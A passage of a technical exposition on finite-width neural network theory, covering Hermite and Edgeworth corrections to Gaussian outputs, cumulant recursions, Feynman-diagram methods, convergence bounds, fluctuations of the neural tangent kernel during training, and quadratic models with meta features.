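The polynomial in brackets is the fourth Hermite polynomial, and the formula is the start of the Edgeworth expansion, which refines the central limit theorem. The Gaussian limit is much less reliable for rare outputs than for typical ones. With one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, $\kappa_4=0.15$, and the correction raises the density by 1.9% at zero, lowers it by about 1.3% at one standard deviation and raises it by 19% at three standard deviations. The probability of an output more than three standard deviations from zero rises from 0.27% to about 0.37%.

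The next term in the series uses the sixth cumulant, which for this network is $660/n^2$, or 0.066. The series divides the sixth cumulant by 720 and the fourth cumulant, 0.15, by 24, so the sixth-order coefficient is about 70 times smaller than the fourth-order one.

Several numerical tests support the Hermite correction. In *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes*, Antognini (2019) drew 100 million random networks with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and recorded their outputs at a fixed input. The difference between the outputs' cumulative distribution and a Gaussian one closely followed the predicted curve. Antognini then varied the width from 8 to 148 neurons, with 10 million networks at each width. The deviation shrank as $n^{-1.07}$, close to the predicted $n^{-1}$, and most of the discrepancy between the exponents came from the narrowest networks.

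These networks had uniformly distributed weights, the default in the software. Their outputs are not exactly Gaussian even with the hidden layer held fixed, so the random variance is not the only source of the correction. The Hermite polynomial stays the same, but its coefficient changes. For a network with one input number and one hidden ReLU layer, scaled to output variance 1, the fourth cumulant is 15/*n* with Gaussian weights and only about 3.5/*n* with uniform weights, because a uniform distribution has no tails. The infinite-width limit depends on the output weights only through their variance, whereas the first correction also depends on their fourth moment.

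Yaida tested deeper networks, with two hidden layers of *n* and 2*n* neurons and a single MNIST digit as input. Across a million draws of the weights, the predicted output distribution matched the measured one down to *n* of about 10 for linear networks and about 30 for ReLU networks. By the recursion, the variance of $\widehat K$ is about $0.30K^2$ in the linear network at *n* = 10 and about $0.25K^2$ in the ReLU network at *n* = 30, so the first-order formula starts to fail at a similar level of fluctuation in both, despite the different widths.

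Nica and Ortmann simulated a single neuron of a ReLU network of width 100 after 2, 4 and 8 layers, with about 17 million samples at each depth. The corrected density fitted better than the Gaussian at all three depths. For linear networks of width 32, the fit was good in the bulk of the distribution and worst in the tails, where the polynomial keeps growing relative to the Gaussian but the true density does not. The correction therefore improves estimates of moderately rare outputs but is unreliable for extremely rare ones.

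### Neurons as interacting particles

Physicists prefer to describe a distribution by its action, $S=-\log p$, up to a constant. For a layer at infinite width the action at one input is $\sum_i z_i^2/2K$. It has a separate term for each neuron, so the neurons are independent, like free particles. At order 1/*n* there is a new term,

$$-\frac{V}{8nK^4}\Big(\sum_i z_i^2\Big)^2 ,$$

along with a small change to the quadratic one. Multiplying out the square gives a product $z_i^2z_j^2$ for every pair of neurons, and these products are the interactions. Their strength is of order 1/*n*, and it depends on the network's input through *K* and *V*.

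The quartic term here has the opposite sign to the one in the deformed Gaussian that Roberts and Yaida use to introduce perturbation theory. Theirs makes large values of *z* less likely, while this one makes them more likely, consistent with the heavier tails of a mixture. With this sign, $e^{-S}$ grows without bound at large *z*, so it cannot be a probability density. The action is only useful for expanding averages to first order, which gives the Hermite formula again.

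In *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*, Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023) turned this picture into a method of calculation. They represented each term in the expansion of a cumulant by a drawing called a Feynman diagram. Every interaction in a diagram carries a factor of 1/*n*, so it is easy to see which diagrams matter at a given order. The group used this method to rederive Yaida's recursion and to obtain new recursions for the sixth and eighth cumulants.

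In the action for a whole layer, each neuron interacts with all *n* neurons of the layer, so interactions of strength 1/*n* could add up to an effect of order 1. These effects have to cancel, because adding neurons to a layer cannot change the distribution of the neurons already there. Yaida avoids the problem by writing the action only for the output layer, whose size stays fixed as the hidden layers grow. Banta and colleagues instead add auxiliary variables, called ghosts after a similar device in particle physics, whose contributions cancel the unwanted terms exactly.

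### One condition for all the cumulants

Critical initialisation keeps the infinite-width kernel from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth, but an individual network stays close to this average behaviour only if the higher cumulants are also controlled. Each cumulant has its own recursion and, with several inputs, takes many values. Only $C_W$ and $C_b$ can be tuned, so it is not obvious that any choice of them could control every cumulant.

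Banta and colleagues showed that one condition, $\chi_\parallel = 1$, is enough for small changes in cumulants of every order to pass through the layers undiminished. A small change in the kernel is multiplied by $\chi_\parallel$ at the next layer, and the recursion for *V* multiplies a small change in *V* by $\chi_\parallel^2$. They used diagrams to show that the factor for the cumulant of order 2*k* is $\chi_\parallel^k$. If $\chi_\parallel$ is 0.9, then after 50 layers only 0.5% of a change in the kernel is left, and less than 0.003% of a change in the fourth cumulant.

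With several inputs, the single number $\chi_\parallel$ becomes an array containing the derivative of every covariance in the next layer with respect to every covariance in the current one. Banta and colleagues showed that at critical initialisation this array is the identity at the fixed point that the kernel approaches in deep layers. A small change in one covariance therefore carries over unchanged to the next layer and does not affect the other covariances. As a result, all the cumulants follow power laws in the depth near the fixed point. The result holds to leading order in 1/*n* for scale-invariant activation functions such as the ReLU, and for the class of functions such as tanh, for which the critical variance slowly falls to zero.

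A network with power-law behaviour can still move away from Gaussian as depth grows, because every layer adds its own randomness. In a critical tanh network without biases, $K$ falls as $1/(2\ell)$, and the recursion gives $V\approx1/(6\ell)$ for large $\ell$. The ratio $V/K^2$, which measures how non-Gaussian the distribution is, therefore grows as $2\ell/3$. In a ReLU network without biases, $V/K^2$ grows by 5 per layer at every value of $C_W$, because changing $C_W$ only rescales the signal. Critical initialisation in the ReLU network therefore stabilises the absolute size of the cumulants but does not affect their relative size.

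### How fast the distribution becomes Gaussian

The calculations so far give the leading term of a series. Proving that the series describes real networks requires a bound on everything left out. Mathematicians usually state such bounds as a distance between the network's output distribution and its Gaussian limit. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. For the network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, the Hermite formula gives a distance of about 0.009, so the Gaussian probability of any event is off by at most about 0.9 percentage points.

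With Gaussian weights, this distance shrinks as 1/*n*, even though $\widehat K$ differs from its mean by about $1/\sqrt n$. Values above and below the mean have opposite effects on the output distribution, and these cancel to first order. The remaining effect is proportional to the variance of $\widehat K$, which is of order 1/*n*. Nica and Ortmann prove this and also show that the Hermite-corrected density has an error of order $1/n^2$. Doubling the width therefore halves the error of the Gaussian and quarters that of the corrected density.

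They credit the 1/*n* rate for a single output to Favaro and colleagues (2025) and its extension to several inputs and neurons to Celli and Peccati (2025), who also proved that no faster rate is possible. They also mention work by Celli in which a longer expansion reaches an error of $n^{-m}$ for any chosen *m*.

The results for multiple inputs generally require the limiting covariance matrix to have full rank, meaning that no output is a fixed linear combination of the others. A linear network without biases violates this condition whenever there are more inputs than coordinates in each input.

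For weights that are not Gaussian, the known bounds are weaker. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2026) proves a bound for any independent weights with finite moments, without requiring a full-rank covariance. The bound is on the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It falls roughly as $n^{-1/6}$ for one hidden layer and $n^{-1/36}$ for two, and each further layer divides the exponent by 6. Halving the bound for two hidden layers would take about 69 billion times the width. Balasubramanian and Ross attribute much of this slowness to a smoothing step that their proof repeats at every layer, so the rate is weak evidence of how real networks behave.

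*Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) improves the rate to $1/\sqrt n$ at any fixed depth, for activation functions with bounded slope. For one input, the bound holds in both total variation and Wasserstein distance. For several inputs, it holds in a weaker distance that compares probabilities only on convex sets, and it needs extra conditions on the activation function and the limiting covariance.

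The gap between the $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$ rates partly reflects a real difference between weight distributions. If the weights have a skewed distribution, a ReLU network's output can have a third cumulant of order $1/\sqrt n$. This cumulant is zero when the weights are symmetric. Antognini used uniform weights, which are symmetric, and the measured deviation fell at close to $1/n$, as expected. Practitioners almost always draw weights from symmetric distributions, so $1/n$ is the more realistic guide for them.

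Because Celli's constants are explicit, the bound also shows that the limit stays Gaussian if the depth grows with the width, provided that the depth grows no faster than $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$. This quantity rises only from 1.9 at a width of 100 to 2.7 at a width of a million. Celli notes that the condition is stricter than necessary in some cases. For example, the bound is of order *L*/*n* for a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and one input.

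All these results compare outputs at a fixed, finite set of inputs. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, note that the constants usually grow with the number of inputs *N*. For polynomial activation functions, they show that one earlier bound is of order $\sqrt{N/n}$, which is uninformative unless the network has more neurons than inputs. Measuring the error per input removes this growth. They then prove a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ on the largest gap between the random network and a matching Gaussian process over a whole region of inputs.

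Their theorem covers one hidden layer with a polynomial activation function, so it excludes ReLU and tanh. Favaro and colleagues had already proved a bound for the network's output as a whole function, at any depth, but only for smooth activation functions and with the slower rate $n^{-1/8}$. No one has yet proved that a deep ReLU network approaches its Gaussian process, as a function, at the rate of $1/n$ that the perturbative calculation suggests for individual outputs.

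### Fixed weights and random inputs

The cumulants above describe how an output varies over the weights at a fixed input, but a user has one network and feeds it many inputs. Physicists call an average over the weights annealed and an average for one set of weights quenched, and the two can differ greatly.

For example, the output of a random ReLU network with one hidden layer has mean 0 over the ensemble at any input, and we can scale it to have variance 1. Two independent random inputs of high dimension are nearly orthogonal, and the network's outputs at two such inputs have a correlation of about 0.318 over the ensemble. If we average one network's output over random inputs, the result therefore varies across the ensemble with a variance of about 0.318, or a standard deviation of about 0.56. Each network has its own positive or negative offset, and these offsets average to zero over the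 ensemble.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, researchers at the Alignment Research Center calculated this offset from the weights. They start with the cumulants of the input distribution and update them layer by layer through to the output. The usual method is to run many random inputs through the network and average the results.

In the ensemble, all the neurons in a layer are statistically alike, and at one input the two numbers *K* and *V* are enough at leading order. With fixed weights, each neuron has its own mean and variance, and the covariance between two different neurons is typically of size $1/\sqrt n$ instead of exactly zero, so the algorithm has to store whole arrays of cumulants. It also has to separately treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, because they do not shrink with width. When the researchers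 left out this step and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

With both steps in place, tracking cumulants up to order *k* gives a mean squared error of order $1/n^k$. The researchers proved this for polynomial activation functions and found the same scaling in ReLU networks. In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

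The researchers are mainly interested in rare events. In one test they replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding it. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, the algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would most likely contain no such event. The researchers hope to train networks to avoid dangerous behaviour too rare to show up in training, but their guarantees hold only for random weights.

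## How the neural tangent kernel fluctuates and changes at finite width

In the infinite-width limit, the NTK is the same for every network in the ensemble and stays constant during training. At finite width, the average NTK over the ensemble differs from this limit, each network's NTK varies around that average, and it changes during training.

A small example separates these three effects. Take one hidden layer of *n* linear neurons and the single input *x* = 1, with all weights drawn from a Gaussian of variance 1:

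$$f=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n a_jw_j,\qquad \Theta=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\big(a_j^2+w_j^2\big).$$

The activation function is linear, but the output is a sum of products of weights, so its derivatives depend on the weights and Θ can change. Before training, Θ has mean 2 and variance 4/*n*. If we train on one example with correct output *y*, then

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\eta\,\Theta\,(f-y),\qquad \frac{d\Theta}{dt}=-\frac{4\eta}{n}\,f\,(f-y).$$

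So $\Theta^2-4f^2/n$ stays constant during training, which gives the final kernel exactly. The table compares the three effects. Its last row is for a network that starts with *f* = 0 and Θ = 2 and learns *y* = 3.

| Effect | Order in general | Width 100 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | 1/*n* | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation between initialisations | $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.2 | 0.02 |
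| Change during training | 1/*n* | 0.088 | 0.0009 |

Here Θ is an average over independent neurons, so its mean does not depend on the number of neurons. This holds for any network with one hidden layer. With more hidden layers, each layer's kernel depends nonlinearly on the fluctuating kernels below it, and the mean generally shifts by order 1/*n*.

In a wide network, the spread between initialisations is much larger than the other two effects. But it changes the average prediction only by order 1/*n*, because deviations above and below the mean cancel to first order, as they do for $\widehat K$. A theory of the ensemble's average that is accurate to order 1/*n* therefore has to include all three effects.

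### A chain of equations

To follow the NTK through training, we need its rate of change. Define $O_1=f$ and $O_2=\Theta$, and build each further kernel from the one before:

$$O_{r+1}(x_1,\dots,x_r,x')=\nabla_\theta O_r(x_1,\dots,x_r)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

By the chain rule, gradient descent in small steps then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}O_r(x_1,\dots,x_r)=-\eta\sum_\alpha O_{r+1}(x_1,\dots,x_r,x_\alpha)\,\big(f(x_\alpha)-y_\alpha\big).$$

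For *r* = 1, this is the equation for the output. For *r* = 2, it gives the change in the NTK in terms of a kernel with three inputs, whose change depends on a kernel with four inputs, and so on. Huang and Yau (2019) derived this chain for fully connected networks in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*. The chain is exact at any width but never ends, so it is useful only if the higher kernels are small.

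In the example above, the next four kernels are

$$O_3=\frac{4f}{n},\qquad O_4=\frac{4\Theta}{n},\qquad O_5=\frac{16f}{n^2},\qquad O_6=\frac{16\Theta}{n^2}.$$

Each pair is smaller than the previous one by a factor of order *n*. Huang and Yau proved that, with high probability over the starting weights, the kernels of deep networks have the same sizes at initialisation, up to logarithmic factors in the width.

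The size of $O_3$ explains why the NTK changes by only 1/*n*. In a network with one hidden layer, $O_3$ is $1/\sqrt n$ times an average over neurons of terms of size 1. Counting powers of *n* while ignoring signs therefore gives a change of order $1/\sqrt n$, the bound that Lee and colleagues proved in 2019. But flipping the sign of every output weight leaves the ensemble unchanged while flipping the sign of *f*, and so of $O_3$, which contains three factors of *f*. The terms in the average must then have mean zero, so the average is only about $1/\sqrt n$ and $O_3$ is about 1/*n*, the rate that Lee and colleagues had measured.

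During training, $O_3$ grows at a rate set by $O_4$, which is also of order 1/*n*. Huang and Yau therefore bound the NTK's rate of change at time *t* by $(1+t)/n$, again up to logarithmic factors.

The chain can be cut off by holding the kernel with *p* inputs at its initial value and solving the remaining equations. With *p* = 2, this gives the linearised model with the network's own initial NTK. With *p* = 4, the NTK and $O_3$ change while $O_4$ stays fixed. Each extra level multiplies the bound on the error by about $t/\sqrt n$, so at a width of 10,000 and a training time of 10, it reduces the bound tenfold.

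The theorem holds only up to a training time somewhat less than $\sqrt n$, and this limit is shorter if the NTK matrix has small eigenvalues. The theorem also requires that any small group of training inputs be linearly independent and that the activation function be smooth with bounded derivatives, as tanh is. The ReLU is not smooth, although smooth functions can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

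The time limit is the most restrictive condition in practice. Huang and Yau average the loss over the *N* training examples, so a nearly perfect fit takes time proportional to $N/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix. Their convergence guarantee requires a width of at least about $N^3$, compared with $N^4$ in earlier work. With 1,000 examples, $N^3$ is a billion neurons per layer. In narrower networks, the shortened chain of equations still approximates the early part of training. Vyas and colleagues trained networks far narrower than $N^3$, so their finding that the higher tensors changed significantly does not contradict the theorem.

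### The dNTK and the ddNTKs

Roberts and Yaida work with the separate pieces of $O_3$ and $O_4$. Write $f_\mu$ for the derivative of the output with respect to the parameter $\theta_\mu$, and $f_{\mu\nu}$ and $f_{\mu\nu\rho}$ for its second and third derivatives. The **dNTK** combines the second derivatives of the output at one input with its first derivatives at two others:

$$\mathrm{d}\Theta(x_0;x_1,x_2)=\sum_{\mu,\nu}f_{\mu\nu}(x_0)\,f_\mu(x_1)\,f_\nu(x_2).$$

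By the product rule, $O_3(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\mathrm{d}\Theta(x_1;x_2,x_3)+\mathrm{d}\Theta(x_2;x_1,x_3)$, so the dNTK determines how the NTK starts to change. In a network with no hidden layers, the second derivatives with respect to the parameters are zero, so the dNTK is zero and the NTK never changes.

Differentiating the dNTK once more produces two kinds of term, the **ddNTKs**:

$$\mathrm{dd_I}\Theta(x_0;x_1,x_2,x_3)=\sum_{\mu,\nu,\rho}f_{\mu\nu\rho}(x_0)\,f_\mu(x_1)\,f_\nu(x_2)\,f_\rho(x_3),$$

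$$\mathrm{dd_{II}}\Theta(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=\sum_{\mu,\nu,\rho}f_{\mu\nu}(x_1)\,f_{\nu\rho}(x_2)\,f_\mu(x_3)\,f_\rho(x_4).$$

The kernel $O_4$ is a sum of two terms of type I and four of type II. In the linear example the third derivatives are zero, so the type I terms vanish. Each type II term equals Θ/*n*, so the total is 4Θ/*n*, as above.

### Counting powers of the width

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, found a quick way to determine how fast the average of any such quantity shrinks with width. Write the quantity as a product of *m* factors, each of which is *f* or one of its derivatives. Connect two factors if they share a parameter index that is summed over, so that the factors fall into connected clusters. If $n_e$ clusters have an even number of factors and $n_o$ have an odd number, then the average is at most of order $n^s$, with

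$$s=n_e+\frac{n_o}{2}-\frac m2 .$$

The NTK has two factors in one cluster, so *s* = 1 − 1 = 0 and its mean stays finite at infinite width. The average rate of change of the NTK involves the dNTK times *f*, where the dNTK is a cluster of three factors and *f* is a cluster of one, so *s* = 1 − 2 = −1.

We can see where the rule comes from in a linear network with one hidden layer, $f=n^{-1/2}\sum_j a_jw_j$. The average of a product of independent Gaussian weights is a sum over all ways of pairing them. We draw each factor $f$ as a point with two line ends, one for its $a$ and one for its $w$, and join the paired ends. The lines form closed loops. All the points on a loop must refer to the same neuron, so each loop gives one sum over neurons, which contributes a factor of $n$. Each point contributes $n^{-1/2}$.

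The weights in $\mathbb E[f^4]$ can be paired in nine ways. In three of them, the *a*'s and the *w*'s pair in the same way, so each gives two loops and contributes 1. The other six each give one loop and contribute 1/*n*. The total is 3 + 6/*n*, so the fourth cumulant is 6/*n*, which matches the value for linear networks in the last section.

Differentiating two factors with respect to the same weight and summing over all weights gives the same factor as pairing that weight between them, so a shared index forces a line between two points. Every loop has an even number of points, so an even cluster can form its own loop, but an odd cluster has to share one with another odd cluster. The largest possible number of loops is therefore $n_e+n_o/2$, which gives the rule.

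Dyer and Gur-Ari proved the conjecture for linear networks of any depth, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, and for ReLU networks when all inputs are equal. It is unproven for other deep networks. They also tested it on random networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, averaging over 1,000 initialisations at each width and fitting the exponent.

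| Average of | Clusters | Predicted bound | Linear | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| dNTK × *f* | 3 and 1 | −1 | −0.98 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| dNTK × dNTK | 3 and 3 | −2 | −2.05 | −2.01 | −1.99 |
| ddNTK of type I | 4 | −1 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −0.98 |

The third row gives the mean square of the dNTK because a small average could hide large changes of opposite sign in individual networks. The mean square falls as $1/n^2$, so the typical size of the dNTK in a single network falls as $1/n$. In the last row, the linear and ReLU averages shrink faster than the rule requires, which is consistent with the rule being an upper bound.

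The rule also applies at later times. Each time derivative adds two factors to the product. This leaves the order in *n* unchanged if the derivative acts on an odd cluster and lowers it by one if it acts on an even cluster. The NTK is an even cluster, so its first time derivative is of order 1/*n*, and higher derivatives are no larger. Dyer and Gur-Ari conclude that the average change in the NTK over any fixed training time is of order 1/*n*, provided its Taylor series in time remains valid at large width. They also extend the argument to stochastic gradient descent. In networks trained on two classes of MNIST digits for 1,024 steps, the measured change also fell as 1/*n*.

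### What a first-order theory needs

The average of $O_5$ times *f* is of order $1/n^2$, so at order 1/*n* we can ignore $O_5$ and everything above it. The kernel $O_4$ is then constant. Dyer and Gur-Ari integrated the remaining equations and found the NTK's change explicitly. With η = 1,

$$\Theta(x_1,x_2;t)-\Theta(x_1,x_2;0)\approx-\int_0^t\! dt'\sum_\alpha O_3(x_1,x_2,x_\alpha)\,\Delta_\alpha(t')+\int_0^t\! dt'\!\int_0^{t'}\! dt''\sum_{\alpha,\beta}O_4(x_1,x_2,x_\alpha,x_\beta)\,\Delta_\alpha(t')\,\Delta_\beta(t''),$$

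where $\Delta_\alpha(t)$ is the error on training example α under the linearised model, and $O_3$ and $O_4$ have their initial values. The single integral is the change that the initial dNTK causes. The double integral appears because the dNTK itself changes.

In the linear example with *f* = 0 and Θ = 2 at the start, $O_3$ is zero and $O_4$ is 8/*n*. The first-order formula then gives a total change in the kernel of $y^2/n$. For *y* = 3 and a width of 100, this is 0.09, while the exact value is 0.088. At a width of 10, the formula gives 0.9 and the exact value is 0.76, so it overestimates the change by about a fifth.

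Every quantity on the right-hand side is a property of the network before training, so a theory of the ensemble at order 1/*n* requires the joint statistics of the output, the NTK, the dNTK and the ddNTKs at initialisation. The corrections to the two mean kernels, *K* and Θ, and eleven functions of four inputs are enough to describe these statistics. Each of the eleven functions comes from a joint cumulant.

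| Joint cumulant | Functions | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Four preactivations | *V* | Fluctuations of the NNGP kernel |
| Two preactivations and the NTK | *D*, *F* | How the NTK varies with the output |
| Two NTKs | *A*, *B* | Spread of the NTK between initialisations |
| dNTK and one preactivation | *P*, *Q* | Start of the NTK's change in training |
| Mean of the ddNTKs | *R*, *S*, *T*, *U* | Change of the dNTK in training |

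The dNTK has zero mean, by the same sign flip as before, so it appears together with a preactivation. Roberts and Yaida derived a layer-by-layer recursion for each of these functions and used the results to calculate the trained network's predictions.

Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, say they know of no earlier work that systematically used expansions like those of Huang and Yau or Dyer and Gur-Ari to get specific results about how particular models learn. They expand the loss in powers of the training time and sum the series for a simpler problem, writing a large array of numbers as a sum of products. This gives the whole learning curve in some cases, including some where the NTK changes during training.

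### Reading a recursion off a diagram

The rule of Dyer and Gur-Ari gives the power of *n* but not its coefficient. Roberts and Yaida's recursions give both but require long calculations. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) develops diagrams that produce the full recursions. Guillen and colleagues say the method reduces several pages of algebra to a few lines.

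The NTK of a layer has an entry for each pair of neurons, $\Theta_{ij}(x,x')=\nabla_\theta z_i(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta z_j(x')$. If *i* and *j* differ, this entry measures how much a gradient step on neuron *i* moves neuron *j*. It is zero at infinite width but random at finite width, where *F*/*n* is its joint cumulant with the two neurons' preactivations.

We can calculate this cumulant by averaging over the newest layer's weights. These weights connect neurons *i* and *j* to neurons *k* and *l* of the layer below, and the average is

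$$\mathbb E\big[z_i(x_1)z_j(x_2)\Theta_{ij}(x_3,x_4)\big]=\frac{C_W^2}{n^2}\sum_{k,l}\mathbb E\big[\sigma_k(x_1)\sigma_k'(x_3)\,\sigma_l(x_2)\sigma_l'(x_4)\,\Theta_{kl}(x_3,x_4)\big],$$

where everything on the right belongs to the layer below, and $\sigma_k(x)$ is short for $\sigma(z_k(x))$. The sum has *n* terms with *k* = *l*, in which $\Theta_{kk}$ is close to its infinite-width value. It has nearly $n^2$ terms with *k* ≠ *l*, and each of these is of order 1/*n* because it involves the previous layer's *F*. Both groups contribute at order 1/*n*.

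Guillen and colleagues draw one diagram for each group, with solid lines for preactivations and dotted lines for the NTK. The external lines meet in pairs at junctions, which represent averaging over the newest weights. In the diagram for *k* = *l*, both junctions connect to a single white circle, which represents a Gaussian average over one neuron of the layer below. The diagram for *k* ≠ *l* has two circles, one for each neuron, and between them a vertex with four lines, which represents the previous layer's *F*. To get the formula, we multiply the factors for the parts of each diagram, sum over neurons and add the diagrams. The rules exclude all other diagrams at this order.

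For a critical ReLU network at a single input, with preactivations of variance 1, the result is simple:

$$F^{(\ell+1)}=2\ell+F^{(\ell)},\qquad F^{(1)}=0.$$

*F* is therefore 2 in the second layer, 6 in the third and 12 in the fourth. Because *F* is positive, two outputs that start with the same sign tend to be coupled so that raising one also raises the other.

Guillen and colleagues checked that their rules reproduce Roberts and Yaida's recursions for the NTK, the dNTK and the ddNTKs. They also proved that the rules extend to every order in $1/n$. Higher orders need vertices with six, eight or more lines, which stand for higher cumulants of the layer below, but the junctions stay the same. The number of diagrams and functions grows quickly with the order. As an example, they worked out one function of six inputs at order $1/n^2$, and left a full analysis of higher orders to future work.

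### Critical initialisation and the NTK

Banta and colleagues showed that critical initialisation stabilises the cumulants of the preactivations at every order. Guillen and colleagues extended this result to all cumulants that involve the NTK, and therefore to gradients as well as signals.

Their proof follows a small change in one of these cumulants from one layer to the next. In the diagrams, each pair of external lines multiplies the change by a factor that already appears in the infinite-width theory. For the functions *A* and *B*, for example, the factors have the form $C_W\,\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)\sigma'(v)]$, which is χ when the two inputs are equal. At criticality, the factors are 1 for equal inputs and approach 1 for different inputs as the inputs merge in deep layers, so nothing grows or shrinks exponentially. In a ReLU network, the factor for different inputs is about 1 − 3/ℓ at layer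 ℓ, so the product over layers is a power of the depth. As with the preactivations, the cumulants can still grow as powers of the depth.

### When the mean NTK has no correction

The third result applies to activation functions that act the same way on signals of any size, such as the ReLU and the leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero. For such functions, Guillen and colleagues proved that the ensemble mean of Θ(*x*, *x*) equals its infinite-width value at every width. Others had already established this for the ReLU.

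The mean NTK can shift only if the next layer's average kernel depends nonlinearly on the fluctuating variance $\widehat K$ of the layer below, or if the average squared slope depends on $\widehat K$ at all. For a ReLU and a single input, the average of $\sigma^2$ is linear in $\widehat K$, and the average of $\sigma'^2$ depends only on how often the signal is positive, which $\widehat K$ does not affect. Fluctuations in $\widehat K$ therefore leave the mean NTK unchanged. For two different inputs, the averages also depend on the fluctuating angle between their signals, so the mean does shift.

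The theorem covers only the mean, although Guillen and colleagues write at one point that the infinite-width statistics are exact in this case. In a critical network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and preactivations of variance 1, Θ(*x*, *x*) has mean 2 and variance 12/*n*. At width *n* = 100, its standard deviation is about 0.35, or 17% of the mean.

### Numerical tests

Guillen and colleagues tested the corrections to the mean kernels using the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that treats small and large signals differently. They solved the recursions numerically for a four-layer network and compared the results with averages over random networks, using a million networks for the NNGP kernel and 100,000 for the NTK. At widths of about 20 and above, the infinite-width value plus the first correction agreed closely with the measured mean for both kernels. They also measured *V*, *A*, *B*,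 *D* and *F* in the fourth layer and found strong agreement. Solving the recursions for networks of up to five layers took less than an hour on a laptop.

To test the theorem on equal inputs, they sampled five million four-layer ReLU networks. The mean of Θ(*x*, *x*) showed no finite-width correction at any width they tried, while for two different inputs the mean approached its infinite-width limit only as the width grew. Leaky ReLU networks behaved the same way. In GeLU networks, the mean deviated from the limit even for equal inputs.

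They tested stability on ReLU networks of width 200 with up to 30 layers, averaging the NTK over 1,000 initialisations. The mean NTK grew in proportion to depth at the critical value $C_W=2$, grew exponentially above it and shrank exponentially below it. They also measured *A*, *B*, *D* and *F*, using 600 networks in each of ten repetitions, and found that all four followed power laws at the critical value.

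All these tests measure statistics at initialisation. Guillen and colleagues did not train the networks or measure their accuracy, so agreement at widths of 20 and above does not mean that a first-order theory predicts the outputs of a trained network of width 20. The numerical comparisons also leave out *P*, *Q*, *R*, *S*, *T* and *U*, the functions that determine how the NTK changes in training.

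## How learned representations appear at order 1/n

At infinite width, training only chooses coefficients for features fixed by the random starting weights. These features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, and the NTK is their inner product. At order 1/*n*, the NTK changes during training, so the features also change, in a way that depends on the training data. Roberts and Yaida isolate this effect in a small model without neurons before solving for how the network itself trains.

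### A model whose features change

A linear model multiplies each feature $\phi_j(x)$ by a parameter $\theta_j$ and adds up the results. The quadratic model adds a small term with products of parameters:

$$f(x;\theta)=\sum_j\theta_j\,\phi_j(x)+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\sum_{j,k}\theta_j\theta_k\,\psi_{jk}(x).$$

The designer picks the functions $\phi_j$ and $\psi_{jk}$ in advance, and ε is a small number. Roberts and Yaida call the $\psi_{jk}$ meta features, because they determine how the features change. If we differentiate the output with respect to $\theta_j$, we get the effective feature

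$$\phi^{\rm E}_j(x;\theta)=\phi_j(x)+\epsilon\sum_k\theta_k\,\psi_{jk}(x).$$

With a single parameter this is φ + εθψ. Training changes θ, so it also changes the feature.

A simple example has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and ε = 0.1. The training input has φ = 1 and ψ = 0, and its correct output is 1, so any algorithm that fits this example ends at θ = 1. The test input has φ = 0.5 and ψ = 1.

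| At the test input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the linear model | 0 | 0.50 |
| Output of the quadratic model | 0 | 0.55 |
| Effective feature | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The final output is 0.55 rather than 0.6 because the feature grows gradually. As θ goes from 0 to 1, the slope of the output rises from 0.5 to 0.6, averaging 0.55. For parameters that start at zero, the quadratic model's prediction always equals that of a linear model whose features are the average of the initial and final ones.

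The test prediction also depends on the meta feature at the training input. If ψ is 1 there too, the model fits the example when θ + 0.05θ² = 1, which gives θ ≈ 0.95. The test prediction is then about 0.525, so half of the correction disappears. The quadratic term raises the output at the training input, so θ must be smaller to fit the example.

With many parameters and examples, the squared error contains fourth powers of the parameters, and minimizing it generally has no closed-form solution. Roberts and Yaida use perturbation theory, splitting the trained parameters into a free part, which solves the linear problem, and an interacting part of order ε. Given the free part, the equation for the interacting part is linear.

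The quadratic model has no more parameters than the linear one, but its designer has to specify many more functions. With 100 features and one output, it needs 5,050 meta features. Roberts and Yaida hope that well-chosen meta features will reduce overfitting, since they constrain the solution without adding free parameters, but they do not test this on data.

### Nearly-kernel methods

Kernel regression reproduces a linear model's predictions without using its features explicitly. The quadratic model has a similar form. Let $k(x,x')=\sum_j\phi_j(x)\phi_j(x')$ be the kernel, and define a meta kernel with three inputs:

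$$\mu(x_0;x_1,x_2)=\epsilon\sum_{j,k}\psi_{jk}(x_0)\,\phi_j(x_1)\,\phi_k(x_2).$$

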